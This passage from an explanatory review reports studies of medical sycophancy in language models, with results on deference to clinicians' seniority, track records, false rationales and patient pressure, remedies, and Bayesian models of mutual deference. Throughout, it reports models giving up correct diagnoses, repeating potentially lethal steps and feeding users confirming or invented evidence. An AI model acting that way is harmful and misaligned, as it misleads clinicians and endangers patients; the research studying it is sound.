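The gain of 20.4 points and the loss of 5.4 do not fairly compare good and bad influence. The expert list contained the answer, while the misleading list omitted it but did not argue for any particular wrong disease. The 5.4 points therefore measure the effect of a clinician who has overlooked something, and one who firmly favours a wrong diagnosis could do more damage. The cases are also difficult ones from a famous journal, and some models' training data may have included them. Lopez and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised the published answer would be harder to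 mislead, so the true losses could be larger.

### Next steps that could harm the patient

The misleading clinician also proposed tests and treatments. Experienced clinicians rated each one on a World Health Organization scale of potential harm, and 246 carried some risk, from mild harm to death. The table gives the percentage of those 246 that a model repeated in at least one of its 20 runs.

| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
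| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |
| Average of all 21 configurations | 58.4% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 32.1% |

In 14 of the 21 configurations, the models repeated fewer steps as the potential harm grew, so most of them filtered the clinician's suggestions to some extent. But the percentages for the worst category appear to be based on only 27 steps.

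These figures look worse than what a doctor who asks once would see, because a step counts the same whether it appeared in one of 20 runs or in all of them. They also include steps that a model may have proposed without the clinician's input. After subtracting what each model suggested alone, Lopez and colleagues found that this input raised the share of the clinician's harmful steps in an average run by 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and by at most 0.51 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini itself therefore probably suggested most of the steps behind its 39% in the mild column, whereas GPT-4o largely copied the clinician.

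### When the clinician argues back

Lopez and colleagues tested how models respond when a clinician disagrees with them. They kept the runs in which the model's list included the correct diagnosis and asked the model to choose one final diagnosis. The model then received a clinician's message in favor of the correct diagnosis if it had chosen wrongly, or in favor of a wrong one that the NEJM's own experts had found hard to dismiss if it had chosen correctly. Both kinds of message gave five supporting points that fitted the facts of the case.

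*Corrigibility* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrected after the sound argument. *Resilience* is the share of right answers that it kept after the bad one. The last column of the table is their sum minus 1. It is zero for a model that gives way equally often to sound and bad arguments, and 1 for a model that corrects every wrong answer and keeps every right one.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Sum − 1 |
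| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 93–94% | about 0.2 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 0.05 |

Llama and GPT-4o are conformist, yielding to almost any argument, while the reasoning version of Qwen3 is dogmatic and yields to almost none. Their scores in the last column are nearly the same because whether the clinician is right has little effect on how either kind of model responds. The comparison is a little rough, since corrigibility is measured on cases the model got wrong and resilience on cases it got right.

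Extra reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead and also much harder to correct. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the clinician is right. Let p be the share of disagreements in which the clinician is right, and suppose for simplicity that one of the two always is. After the argument, the model's answer is correct with probability

p × corrigibility + (1 − p) × resilience.

Based on the figures in the table, GPT-5 does equally well with and without reasoning when clinicians are right in about 40% of disagreements (p ≈ 0.4). If clinicians are right in 70% of disagreements, GPT-5 ends up correct 77% of the time without reasoning and 47% with it. If they are right in 20%, it ends up correct 61% of the time without reasoning and 80% with it.

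Resilience arguably matters more than this formula implies when the model is used as a safety net, because a doctor who already has the right answer doesn't need the model to change its answer. But a model that rarely changes its answer could also talk a correct doctor into a mistake, and the previous section gave plenty of reason to worry about that.

Giving reasons did not always make a clinician's wrong diagnosis more persuasive. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% when the clinician only named the wrong disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%) than when the clinician did not (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may have examined stated reasons critically but treated a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though their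 experiment can't confirm this. Nearly all the configurations yielded less often to weaker diagnoses, but GPT-4o still yielded in 78.5% of runs to diagnoses that no expert would have listed.

### Seniority, track record and plausible reasons

If models respond to a clinician's authority, the same opinion should be more persuasive from someone more senior. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested this with 308 exam-style questions, each describing a patient and offering five answers. One of the three models was Claude Sonnet 5, newer than any model Lopez and colleagues tested. Only the clinician's title changed between versions of a question. The table shows how often the model took the clinician's answer when it differed from the model's own.

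| Clinician's title | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.7-plus | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical student | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Resident (a doctor in training) | 5.4% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| Attending (a fully qualified doctor) | 7.4% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Domain specialist | 14.4% | 5.8% | 12.8% |

A correct answer from a medical student lowered the accuracy of two of the models. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower than with no opinion, while the same answer from a specialist raised it by 8.8 points. Less relevant details about the person giving the answer had smaller effects. For example, GPT-4o followed a wrong answer from an American physician in 10.9% of cases and from a Cameroonian physician in 8.4%.

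Zhu and colleagues then added a track record. The prompt stated how many of nine earlier cases the physician and the model had each got right, although the model never saw those cases. Claude Sonnet 5 took the physician's answer in 2.4% of disagreements when the prompt said the physician had been wrong every time and the model right, and in 16.6% when the record was reversed. When the physician had the perfect record, the model accepted 69.5% of the physician's valid corrections and gave up 11.1% of its own correct answers.

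Claude Sonnet 5 also deferred more often when more physicians disagreed with it. It abandoned a correct answer in 2.8% of cases when told that one physician disagreed, with no alternative named, and in 39.8% when told that three physicians unanimously disagreed. The effect disappeared when the message added that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer. The model did not look up any guideline, so the claim alone was enough, and a clinician who misremembers a guideline might have just as much influence.

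A written explanation was far more persuasive than a title. In a test of GPT-4o alone, the model received a message from a physician saying that it was wrong and naming another answer. The message overturned 1.2% of correct answers when it included no explanation or title, 31.2% when it included a plausible but false explanation, and 38.7% when it included both the explanation and a senior title. The researchers had produced the false explanations by telling GPT-4o that the wrong option was correct and asking it to justify that option. Genuine explanations of the right answer had an even larger effect, raising the share of errors that GPT-4o corrected from 19.6% to 93.5%.

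So GPT-4o could tell sound reasons from invented ones to some degree on the exam questions, which it barely managed in the NEJM experiment. The exam questions are easier and come with five options, while the wrong diagnoses in the NEJM cases were ones that experts had struggled to rule out. Models may therefore follow a mistaken doctor more often in hard cases than in ordinary ones, and doctors most want a second opinion in hard cases.

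### Repeated pressure

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models responded to repeated pressure from a simulated patient, not a clinician. The models diagnosed 1,391 cases, and the patient then insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis for three rounds without giving any new facts about the illness. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, the models ended up adopting it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. The rates were lower for the two newest commercial models, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted a disease that the researchers had made up, whereas Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, did so half the time.

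GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, mostly to one that the patient had not proposed. Across the models, a patient who voiced doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one. A doctor who challenges a model and gets a new answer therefore can't assume that it is better.

AI models probably defer more to clinicians than to patients. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 medical questions from the websites of the US National Institutes of Health. After a model had answered correctly, a user challenged it with a false claim. The models gave in 9.0% of the time when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% when the user was a layperson. Zhu and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the same objection to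 GPT-4o for ten rounds. GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer at least once in 22.7% of conversations when the user simply disagreed, though usually only briefly, and in 8.3% when the disagreement came from a senior physician. The two experiments used different models and questions, and neither explains why their results conflict.

The timing of the opinion also seems to matter. In trials by Ping and colleagues, models accepted a false claim in 2.5% of cases when it was part of the opening question and in 7.0% when it challenged a correct answer. Invented references made the claim more effective in the opening question but less effective as a challenge. By contrast, a false rationale strongly swayed GPT-4o after it had answered. The rationale may have worked because it included details of the patient's case, which an invented reference does not.

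Rates of 2% to 9% are far below the 97% that Lopez and colleagues found for GPT-4o, partly because Ping and colleagues asked reference questions with settled answers. They also found that susceptibility varied more between questions than between models. In the challenge condition, the odds of a model giving in were about 16 times as high on a susceptible question as on an average one, and 5.6 times as high for a susceptible model as for an average one. A hospital can therefore learn very little from a single sycophancy rate for a model without a description of the questions used to measure it.

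### Models that read images

Text can mislead a model even when it has an image to check. In an experiment described in the first section, text from the wrong patient easily overrode a chest X-ray. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of stated opinions on 24 models, using multiple-choice questions about 2,122 medical images. In each prompt, a patient, a medical student or a physician pushed a wrong answer. The physician might, for instance, be overconfident or influenced by a recent similar case.

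Averaged over the three kinds of physician prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the physician's wrong answer 55% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 47%. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, because without any opinion GPT-4.1 was right on only 66% of the images and Claude on 57%. Yuan and colleagues therefore also counted how often adding the opinion changed the answer, which was 47% for GPT-4.1 and 38% for Claude. The researchers had kept only prompts that misled models in early trials, so the rates reflect skilful pressure more than ordinary conversation. Both models are also now old.

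In spring 2026, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı tested newer models with plainer wording in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*. They gave 200 dental radiology cases, half of them with images, to ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Without a radiologist's opinion, the models were right in 53.5% to 65.0% of cases. Adding one sentence to the prompt saying that a radiologist had judged the finding consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy to between 28.5% and 44.0%.

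In that study, accuracy and sycophancy were similar for cases with and without images. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, asked each question once and worked in Turkish, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other settings. When the models were given the radiologist's opinion, their confidence in wrong answers did not differ significantly from their confidence in right ones. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o after it received advice from a physician with a perfect record. In the condition with high risk and 95% confidence in the evidence, the model's average confidence was 91.5 out of 100 in wrong answers and 92.0 in right ones.

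### How much movement is too much?

A clinician's opinion is evidence, particularly when the clinician has examined the patient, so a sensible model should move towards it. Counting every change of answer in these experiments as sycophancy would penalise models for using that evidence. In the track-record test, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 deferred in one disagreement out of six. If the physician really had been right nine times out of nine and the model wrong all nine times, it should probably have deferred more often, unless the details of the case were strong evidence against the physician's answer.

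*EchoBench* also found that models were more sycophantic in the medical specialties where they were less accurate. Yuan and colleagues regard this as a weakness to fix with better training. But someone who knows little about a subject should give other people's opinions more weight, so some of the extra deference may be appropriate.

To separate reasonable movement from the rest, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for probabilities under three conditions: with no opinion, with the opinion of some third party, and with the same opinion from the user. A third party's opinion carries about as much information as the user's, so any additional shift when the opinion belongs to the user looks like deference to the user. They measured shifts in log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability the model gives:

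total shift = shift for a third party's opinion + extra shift for the user's opinion.

For GPT-4o mini, the total shift was 0.398, of which only 0.075 came from the opinion being the user's. A model that started at 50% would move to 58% if given a third party's opinion and to 60% if given the user's. For a very small Llama model, nearly all of the shift came from the opinion being the user's.

A second measure compares the model's answer with what its own beliefs imply. The model states how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be with and without X. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X once it has the evidence:

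P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))].

When models had already moved further than this, the user's opinion tended to increase their error, but when they had moved too little, it tended to bring them closer to the right figure by accident. Atwell and colleagues used questions about how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or socially acceptable, not medical cases. In a clinic, giving the user's opinion some extra weight would be justified, because the user has often seen the patient and an unnamed third party may not have.

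A tendency to please the user does not easily explain the seniority experiment on its own. The prompts described the clinician in the third person, so the model could disagree without contradicting its user. Zhu and colleagues measured something closer to the part of the shift that occurs when an opinion comes from a third party. It is reasonable for a model to give a specialist's opinion more weight than a student's, but a student's correct answer should not make the model less accurate.

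Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, deal with the objection by removing the evidence. They wrote thousands of prompts about 349 factual claims in which the user sounded more or less convinced but offered no new information, and other AI models estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. For every claim, they then fitted a line:

log-odds of the model's reply = a + b × log-odds of the user's prompt.

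The score is 100 times the average slope b. A model scores zero if its answers don't change with the user's attitude, and 20 if they move a fifth as far as that attitude does. An AI can be as well informed as its users about the subjects of the claims, so there is little reason for the score to be above zero.

| Model (August 2026) | Score in conversation | Score under instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
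| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

In conversation, a user who goes from undecided to 90% sure of a claim would move Gemini 3.7 Flash from 50% to about 59%, and Claude Fable 5 hardly at all. If the user instead assigns a task that takes the claim for granted, the same change would move Gemini to about 81% and Claude to about 60%. One example from Botas and colleagues is a doctor who states that a patient's symptoms clearly show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. Clinicians routinely give this kind of instruction when they use AI to draft notes and letters. The best current models may therefore resist a wrong opinion in a discussion and still write it into the record. These scores come from general claims, however, and the measurements would need repeating with patients' cases.

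If a model gives the doctor's view exactly the weight it deserves, its diagnosis will be more accurate than either party's alone, but it will still be partly based on the doctor's view. So even if a model scored perfectly on these measures, a doctor would be wrong to treat its answer as an independent second opinion.

### Why models defer

The usual explanation is how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree, even when the user is wrong. Yuan and colleagues cite research by Anthropic which found that people often do prefer sycophantic answers. Ping and colleagues cite other recent evidence that training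 a model to be warm can make this tendency worse. Lopez and colleagues argue that much of what they saw comes from training for consumer use, where agreeing with the user is more welcome than it should be in a hospital.

Atwell and colleagues used two methods to retrain the small Llama model to update its probabilities consistently. The first reduced its extra shift towards the user from 1.163 to 0.408, and the second reduced it to 0.120. But the second method also made the model much more responsive to third parties, so its total shift fell only from 1.161 to 0.776.

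Medical training does not reliably make models less deferential. In the patient-pressure experiment, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a close wrong answer, compared with 79.2% for Gemma, the general model on which Google built it. In *EchoBench*, however, the medical model LLaVA-Med chose the user's wrong answer 99% of the time, compared with 55% for its general counterpart. LLaVA-Med was poor at following instructions, so its figure may reflect general incompetence more than deference to doctors.

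Preference training probably does not fully explain why models follow clinicians who are wrong. An LLM generates its answer from everything in the prompt, so a list of diagnoses can draw it toward the diseases listed and away from those left out, whoever wrote the list. Most of the research on training is also about open agreement with users. None of the clinical experiments separates the effect of training from the effect of having the clinician's text in the prompt.

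### What reduces it, and at what cost

Lopez and colleagues tried several remedies that a hospital could apply without retraining a model. The simplest was to put a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's opinion. They also tried telling the model that its user was inexperienced, and combining the two. In GPT-5 without extra reasoning, misleading reasoning had cut the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and each of these changes eliminated that drop. The changes also worked in Gemini 3 Flash and largely worked in Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models still benefited from expert reasoning.

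Moderately harmful steps also became rarer. The share that the three models repeated in more than half their runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2% on average. The most dangerous steps were harder to remove. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the death-tier steps at least once before the new prompts, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the changes did little to restore the correct diagnosis to first place.

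A doctor in a loop of mutual deference is also often quite confident, and will not volunteer the sentence about uncertainty. Software could add it to every query, but that would sometimes misrepresent a doctor who has good reason to be confident. The medical-student result from Zhu and colleagues suggests that models can discount correct advice when its source seems weak, although Lopez and colleagues saw no such effect in their test.

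More reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's losses and raised its accuracy when working alone from 75.5% to 82.5%. However, it takes more computing time and made the model much harder to correct. It did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Another remedy is to run the same query many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half the runs. This lowered the average share of steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% for those that could cause death, and from 41.0% to 9.7% for those that could cause severe harm. These figures overstate the improvement because the starting figures count any step that appeared even once in 20 runs, and a doctor who asks once would see fewer. The filter also discarded 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps. It can't remove harmful steps that a model repeats in most runs, as GPT-4o did with 29.6% of the steps that could cause death.

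Yuan and colleagues gave image-reading models two worked examples in the prompt, one of a model blindly agreeing and one of a model reasoning for itself. Across all the biased prompts, this reduced how often GPT-4.1 chose the user's wrong answer from 59% to 34%, with no loss of accuracy on neutral questions. Ping and colleagues instead put the verified answer in the model's instructions, which only reduced the share of challenges the models gave in to from 7.8% to 6.3%.

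These remedies all leave the clinician's opinion in the prompt and are meant to weaken its effect. For the models that conform most to the clinician's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own list of diagnoses before entering that opinion. A later section examines this approach.

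## What does agreement prove when each side defers to the other?

A model that sometimes gives way to its user can still be a useful check, and Bayes' rule shows how useful. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence: how much more probable the evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. The two combine by multiplication:

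new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies the odds of disease by four, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged because the evidence turns up equally often in people with and without the disease.

### A worked example

Suppose 20% of patients with the symptoms in the invented case have pneumonia, and the doctor suspects it three times as often in patients who have it as in patients who don't. The suspicion then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the odds of pneumonia from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

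The doctor now consults a model without telling it that pneumonia is suspected. The model diagnoses pneumonia in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds of pneumonia to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Suppose the doctor does mention the suspicion, and the model switches to pneumonia in half the cases where it would have disagreed. It now agrees in 90% of the patients who have pneumonia (the original 80% plus half of the other 20%) and in 60% of those who don't (20% plus half of 80%). The ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the correct probability is 53%. A doctor who doesn't know that the model switches will still multiply the odds by 4 and put the probability at 75%.

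Among 700 patients in whom the doctor suspects pneumonia, 300 have it. An independent model agrees with the doctor on 240 of those 300 and wrongly agrees on 80 of the other 400. If the model switches to the doctor's diagnosis in half the cases where it would have disagreed, it adds 30 correct agreements and 160 wrong ones. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of switching.

| How often the model switches | Agreements per 700 patients | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Correct probability of pneumonia |
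| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 320 | 4.0 | 75% |
| 10% of the time | 358 | 2.9 | 69% |
| 25% | 415 | 2.1 | 61% |
| 50% | 510 | 1.5 | 53% |
| 75% | 605 | 1.2 | 47% |
| Always | 700 | 1.0 | 43% |

The first few times the model switches its answer to match the clinician's weaken agreement as evidence the most. An independent model rarely agrees with a mistaken suspicion, so even a few agreements that come from deference make agreement a noticeably less reliable sign that the clinician is right.

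Disagreement from a model that sometimes switches to the doctor's answer is as informative as disagreement from an independent model. When the model switches half the time, it still disagrees with the doctor on 10% of the patients with pneumonia and 40% of those without, a ratio of 0.25. The independent model disagrees on 20% and 80%, which is the same ratio, so disagreement from either model lowers the probability of pneumonia to 16%. But the switching model disagrees on only 190 of the 700 patients, compared with 380 for the independent one. A doctor who knows that a model tends to agree should therefore give its agreement less weight, but give its disagreement as much weight as an independent model's.

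All this assumes that the model defers equally often to right and wrong suspicions, as GPT-4o nearly did when clinicians argued with it in the NEJM experiment. A model that weighs the doctor's reasons could do better. If it switched in 50% of the cases where the doctor was right and only 10% where the doctor was wrong, its agreement would raise the probability to 71% and its disagreement would lower it to 9%. Compared with the independent model, its agreement would be slightly weaker evidence, but its disagreement would be stronger. Its agreement would be stronger evidence too only if it deferred to correct suspicions at more than 16 times the rate it deferred to mistaken ones.

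Training a model to ignore its user entirely could also make it worse at updating on useful information from that user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that sycophancy and useful updating use some of the same components inside a model, so reducing one risks reducing the other.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

Philosophers have looked for a general rule about when extra opinions count. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three equally able classmates' answers. Two give the same answer and the third gives a different one. This favours the answer the two share, unless one of them copied from the other. Jennifer Lackey objected that a copier may still contribute something, for instance by double-checking the answer before writing it down.

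Barnett's account can accommodate this, because it says a second opinion adds nothing only if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. A classmate who really checks might have found a mistake, so their agreement was not guaranteed and carries some weight. In *When experts disagree*, Coady also rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing when they are not independent. In the table, agreement keeps some value until the model switches every time, which fits both views.

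Based on Barnett's criterion, doctors could ask before reading a reply how likely the model was to agree with them even if they were wrong. In the example, that probability is 20% for the independent model and 60% for the one that switches half the time.

### Counting shared evidence twice

People can agree predictably without copying one another. Barnett describes one person who sexes chickens by their head movements and millions who sex them by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. If the millions say a particular chicken is male and the one person says it is female, an onlooker should consider it equally likely to be male or female, because the millions are all using the same method and would all get the same answer.

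A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray are partly in this position, even if neither has seen the other's opinion. The 75% in the worked example depended on their mistakes being unrelated, but in practice those mistakes often have the same cause.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model each party's evidence as a collection of cues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the two are equally well informed, the correct method is to express both opinions as log-odds, so that combining them means adding instead of multiplying, and to give each a weight of

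1/(1 + λ).

The weights are 1 with no overlap and one half with complete overlap, so two copies of the same evidence count once. Suppose a doctor and an AI each start from even odds and reach 75%. Their combined probability should be 90% if they share no evidence, but 81% if the doctor already has half of the AI's cues. A doctor who ignores the overlap will believe 90% in both cases.

In that example, double counting inflates confidence but doesn't change which diagnosis is more likely, because the two weights shrink together. When one party is better informed, double counting can also lead to the wrong decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that an informative AI signal can worsen the decisions of someone who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own. At intermediate levels of overlap, it is best to withhold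 a weak AI until it is good enough to outweigh the harm from double counting. Kong and colleagues add that when a person fully trusts the AI and shares more than half its cues, a more capable AI can lower accuracy by supplying more evidence to double-count.

An AI can get better at diagnosis without becoming more independent of the doctor. If it improves by picking up more cues at random from the same pool, the expected share of its cues that the doctor already has stays the same. Reducing that share requires an AI that specifically learns cues the doctor lacks.

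The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made this mistake and also underweighted the AI. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 participants, but the radiologists gave its evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own opinion a weight of 0.88.

Double counting is clearest when the AI's prediction is uncertain. When the AI put the probability of a finding between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw its prediction reported higher probabilities on average than they did without it, whereas correct updating would have lowered them. A plausible explanation is that such a prediction is above the usual rate for the finding, so radiologists treat it as new evidence for the finding. But the radiologist has already seen the shadow that raised the AI's estimate, and an uncertain prediction based on the same shadow is, if anything, a reason for doubt.

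Giving the AI too little weight is a mistake when its judgment is independent, but it limits the damage from double counting when each side defers to the other. Kong and colleagues therefore argue that full trust is not always the best target for someone who neglects the overlap between their own information and the AI's. In their analysis of a general test in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with an LLM's help, participants gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people put too much weight on their own first assessment compared with the AI's.

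### A simple feedback model

In the worked example, the doctor's opinion passes to the model and back once, but in a conversation this can happen repeatedly. The following equations are a simplified illustration of the repeated case, and nobody has fitted them to data from doctors.

Let c be the doctor's confidence in the diagnosis and m the model's, both in log-odds. Let c₀ be what the doctor would believe without the model, and m₀ what the model would conclude without the doctor. Each then adds a fraction of the other's current opinion:

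c = c₀ + αm

m = m₀ + βc

Here α is how much the doctor defers to the model and β how much the model defers to the doctor. Putting the second equation into the first gives c = c₀ + αm₀ + αβc, and therefore

c = (c₀ + αm₀) / (1 − αβ).

The feedback requires both kinds of deference, because if either α or β is zero, the denominator is 1 and neither side's confidence returns to it through the other. If αβ reaches 1, the equations have no stable solution and confidence grows without limit.

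Suppose the doctor starts at c₀ = 1, a probability of 73%, and the model starts at m₀ = 0, or 50%. The model contributes no evidence, so the doctor should stay at 73%. Instead, the doctor's confidence rises to 79% when α = β = 0.5 and to 94% when α = β = 0.8.

At the lower setting, one exchange raises the doctor's confidence to 78%, close to its limit. At the higher setting, confidence rises from 73% to 84%, 89% and 91% over three exchanges and keeps climbing. Long conversations therefore matter most when both sides defer heavily, since a mild loop has nearly its full effect after a single question.

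The loop also weakens the effect of a model's disagreement. Suppose the doctor is 73% confident in a diagnosis and the model, judging only from the case, is 73% confident that the diagnosis is wrong (m₀ = −1). With α = 0.8, the doctor's confidence falls to 55% if the model ignores the doctor's opinion, but only to 64% if the model defers with β = 0.8.

The results are quite different if the two sides average their opinions. Then

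c = (1 − α)c₀ + αm

m = (1 − β)m₀ + βc

and with α = β = 0.5 the doctor ends at 66%, *less* confident than at the start, because the model's lack of an opinion pulls the doctor towards 50%. Averaging can never leave both sides more confident than the more confident of them was at first. So deferring to each other is not enough to inflate confidence. Inflation occurs when someone adds a borrowed opinion to their own as though it were new evidence.

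Averaging doesn't always work, though. If a doctor and an independent model each start from even odds and reach 75%, combining their evidence correctly gives 90%, while averaging leaves the estimate at 75%. The right method depends on where the model's opinion came from, which the doctor usually can't see.

The closest measured counterpart to α is 0.26, the weight that Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI's evidence. With that value and β = 0.5, the doctor in the illustration would go from 73% to only 76%, or to 79% if the model adopted the doctor's full opinion (β = 1). But those radiologists saw only probabilities, from software that couldn't receive their opinions. A chatbot that gives fluent reasons may well have more influence.

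### Models that count the same report twice

Repeated reports can also shift a model's answers without adding evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models invented reports, each labelled as a new observation or a relay of an earlier one. After eight relays that added no evidence, the answers of models with ordinary training for the task had shifted by about one unit of log-odds on average. That is enough to move a belief from 50% to 73%, although the shifts could go in either direction.

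A training method that penalised the models for reacting to relays cut the drift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new observations. It also reduced the drift in a simulated human–AI loop, in which simulated people sent a model more copies of its own report when it was more confident.

The prompt in this experiment gave the source of every report, but medical records often omit the source when a suspicion passes from one note to the next.

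### Evidence chosen to fit the user's hypothesis

An AI can inflate confidence without stating an opinion, by choosing which evidence to present. Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyze this formally in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their imaginary user has seen initial data d₀ and believes each hypothesis h with probability p(h | d₀). The user picks a hypothesis h\* at random, weighted by those probabilities, and tells the chatbot. An honest chatbot would reply with data drawn from the world, but a sycophantic one replies with data drawn from p(d | h\*), the data the world would produce if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as usual.

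The proof averages the user's new belief over every hypothesis the user might have named and every reply the chatbot might have given. The probability of each reply then cancels with the denominator in Bayes' rule, leaving

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀),

where d₁ is the chatbot's reply. On average, users are no closer to the truth than before. But an individual who keeps receiving examples generated from h\* becomes steadily more certain of h\*.

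Suppose 100 doctors all think pneumonia is 70% likely and a clot 30% likely, and each names one diagnosis to an AI, choosing in proportion to those beliefs. About 70 will name pneumonia and 30 a clot. If the AI builds its replies around the diagnosis each doctor named, then after enough replies about 70 doctors will be sure of pneumonia and 30 sure of a clot, though none has learned anything about the patient. Their only error is to treat the replies as independent evidence, when the replies were based on the diagnoses they had named.

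Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences. In the three conditions with specific instructions, every sequence was supposed to fit the true rule.

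| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version of the chatbot, told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, led 11.8% to the rule.

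The uninstructed chatbot performed much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who received random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the uninstructed chatbot. They also lost a lot of confidence, which was largely appropriate because 70% of them were still wrong.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Confirming sequences raised confidence by 30 points relative to contradicting ones, but the difference in discovery between those two groups (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance. The uninstructed chatbot did worse than the contradicting one, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random-sequence group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 was trying to please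 people or took a stated guess as a request for examples of it.

### Spirals in an ideal reasoner

Longer conversations can drive even a perfectly logical user to near-certainty in something false. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question. Each round has four steps:

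1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of data, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one. With probability π it gives whichever report best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to invent it, and otherwise it reports one of the two honestly at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

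A user who trusts the chatbot treats every report as having a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Twelve more reports for the false answer than against it are enough to raise that user's confidence in that answer from 50% to over 99%, the level the researchers counted as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π.

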